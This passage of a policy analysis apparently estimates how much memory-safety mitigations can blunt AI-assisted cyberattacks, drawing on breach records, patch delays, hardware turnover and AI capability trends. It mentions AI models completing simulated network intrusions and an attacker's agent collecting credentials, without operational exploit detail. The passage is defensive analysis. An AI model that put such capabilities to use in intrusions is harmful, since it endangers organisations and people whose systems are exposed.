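The lack of novelty could mean that mitigations are working, but a good part of it is probably because attackers don't yet have the best models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks to cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. In April, IAPS estimated that China's AI developers would match Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November or sooner. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, and Mythos Preview completed 22. The open-weight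 model Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July, apparently on the same test.

So attackers using open models in the autumn probably had models close to Opus 4.6 in ability, which could exploit a weakly defended network but almost never wrote an exploit without human help. If so, the records from 2026 are weak evidence of how well mitigations will work against attackers in 2027.

### What share of attacks mitigations could stop

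The recorded attacks fall into four groups, which overlap because a known flaw can be of any type.

| Method | Examples | Do memory mitigations apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory corruption | About 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025 | Yes |
| Web and logic flaws | The SAP, Oracle and SharePoint flaws; the AI-built login bypass | No |
| Stolen credentials and deception | Voice phishing; the keys that GTG-1002's agent collected | No |
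| Known flaws left unpatched | Old weaknesses that AI agents find by searching | Only if the flaw corrupts memory |

A rough estimate of the share that mitigations address is the share of intrusions that begin with an exploit, multiplied by the share of exploited flaws that corrupt memory:

32% × 35% ≈ 11%

Using Verizon's 31% gives the same result. The true share for companies is probably lower, because the 35% includes zero-days in phones and browsers, while company break-ins often begin with a server or a network device. If only a fifth of the flaws used against companies corrupt memory, the result is about 6%. A perfect mitigation against memory corruption would therefore have blocked roughly one in ten of the recorded ways in.

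The 11% estimate suggests that mitigations alone are unlikely to offset the advantage AI gives attackers, but it understates their value. Attackers choose their methods partly in response to mitigations, so if software makers switched off ASLR and browser sandboxes, memory corruption would quickly account for more than 11% of intrusions. The estimate also covers only how attackers first get in. An attacker who enters with a stolen password may still need a kernel exploit to take full control of the machine, and mitigations can stop that step.

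Company records also leave out the majority of people for whom these protections matter most. A journalist whose phone is infected with spyware doesn't usually appear in Mandiant's or Verizon's figures, even though nearly the whole attack may depend on memory errors.

### Why AI is hard to see in the records

Someone investigating a break-in finds altered files and network logs, which seldom show whether a person or a model chose the commands. Google recognised that the zero-day was AI-built because the script contained long teaching-style comments and an invented severity score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. AI developers can see how people misuse their own models, but nobody can monitor an open model running on an attacker's own computer.

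It can also be impossible to work out how attackers got in. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a program that spies install on network equipment, and says it has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, and these devices often can't run the usual monitoring software.

This would weaken memory tagging on such equipment, since wrong guesses do little to hinder an attacker if nobody investigates the resulting crashes. Even on better-monitored systems, the victims in Mandiant's cases took a median of 14 days to discover an intruder, up from 11 the year before, and they found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases.

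Many of these figures come from companies that sell security products. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* warns that organisations are falling behind on patches, and Tenable sells software that finds missing patches. Such companies have little reason to publish reassuring results, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. The NCSC, which has no products to sell, gives the least alarming account of new techniques.

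### How long fixes take to install

Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. If both figures describe the same vulnerabilities, the median can cover only the fixed ones, so the typical delay is longer than 43 days.

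Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before. All this happened before AI searches multiplied the number of fixes in Chrome, Linux and Android.

Faster exploit writing makes the same delay in installing a fix more dangerous. Before AI, RAND's specialists took a median of 22 days to write an exploit. If an attacker working at that speed started on the day a fix came out, an organisation that installed the fix after 43 days would be exposed for 21 days. If the attacker used AI to write the exploit in one day, the organisation would be exposed for 42 days, twice as long.

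A mitigation would have to add about three weeks to the AI's work to restore the old window. Installing the fix three weeks earlier would have the same effect and would also work against flaws that don't involve memory. In the controlled experiments, protections either stopped an exploit altogether or delayed it by hours. A mitigation that only slows attackers down is therefore a poor substitute for faster patching, but one that often stops them completely is still valuable to anyone who patches late.

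On 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to go much further by exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours, KBY Technologies reports.

Few factories or power stations could do that. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed fixes monthly or more often. Operators in most sectors installed them quarterly or less often. Nearly half named staff shortages as a main obstacle, and nearly half named the risk of stopping production. The survey came from TXOne Networks, which sells security for such equipment, but both obstacles are plausible. Some of the equipment is so old that its makers no longer offer fixes.

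### Organisations that lag

Protection varies widely between companies, which averages don't show. Murphy and Stone divide companies into "leading-edge" organisations, which invest heavily in security and can change quickly, and "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. deSouza describes companies that track vulnerabilities in spreadsheets and don't patch even the servers that control everyone's logins.

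Trailing-edge organisations tend to spend more on security only after an attack, and they don't pay most of the costs when criminals steal their customers' data. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will make more of them worth attacking and let attackers write exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known. A company that spent the next few years catching up with today's best defenders would therefore still be too slow.

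These records also give reason to doubt how far models of the offence-defence balance apply here. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, both sides can invest more, but a company that doesn't invest more will lose to any attacker who does. Proofs, translated code and AI-written fixes mostly help organisations that can adopt them.

Trailing-edge companies buy much of their technology from leading-edge ones. A small firm with new iPhones and a big cloud provider benefits from Apple's and Google's work without hiring anyone. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the investment reaches trailing-edge companies this way, but they point out that these companies often also depend on software and systems of their own.

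The objection is still a good argument for mitigations in particular. Somebody has to install a fix or set up a firewall, but a protection that is on by default requires no action from the customer. For organisations that are slow to do these things, default protections may be the only ones that work as intended.

Some of the newest protections are off by default. Memory tagging, for example, is off for most Android users and in iPhone apps whose developers haven't opted in.

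### Hardware turnover and the pace of AI

Memory tagging needs a new processor, so it spreads only as fast as people replace their devices. Suppose iPhone owners replace their phones every four years, at a steady rate, and always buy a model with MIE. Fifteen months after the first such model went on sale, 15/48 of iPhones, or about 31%, would have had MIE. The share would have been about 27% two months earlier, when Calif demonstrated the first public bypass on an iPhone. The real shares are probably lower, because many people buy older or second-hand models.

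AI improves much faster than protections spread. According to IAPS, the British government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The table shows how much these capabilities would grow at each rate while a protection spreads.

| Protection | Time to spread | Growth, doubling every 8 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
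| A fix at the median organisation | 43 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| A fix at a plant that installs them quarterly | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| New hardware in phones that people keep for four years | 4 years | 64 times | About 4,000 times |

The last figure can't be taken literally, because few trends last for twelve doublings and twice the capability doesn't mean a model can defeat twice as many mitigations. But even at the slower rate, a chip designer has to plan for attackers far more capable than any that exist when the chip goes on sale. Protections also spread more slowly through equipment that is replaced less often than phones. If a factory keeps its controllers for 15 years and replaces them at a steady rate, half will still lack a new protection after seven and a half years.

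Some mitigations don't require new hardware. Apple delivered its safer memory allocators through ordinary iOS updates, and Google can strengthen Chrome's C++ code in a regular release. These protections spread about as fast as fixes do, and faster where updates are automatic. They can be replaced within months if AI becomes able to bypass them, whereas a weakness in a processor may remain until the owner replaces the processor.
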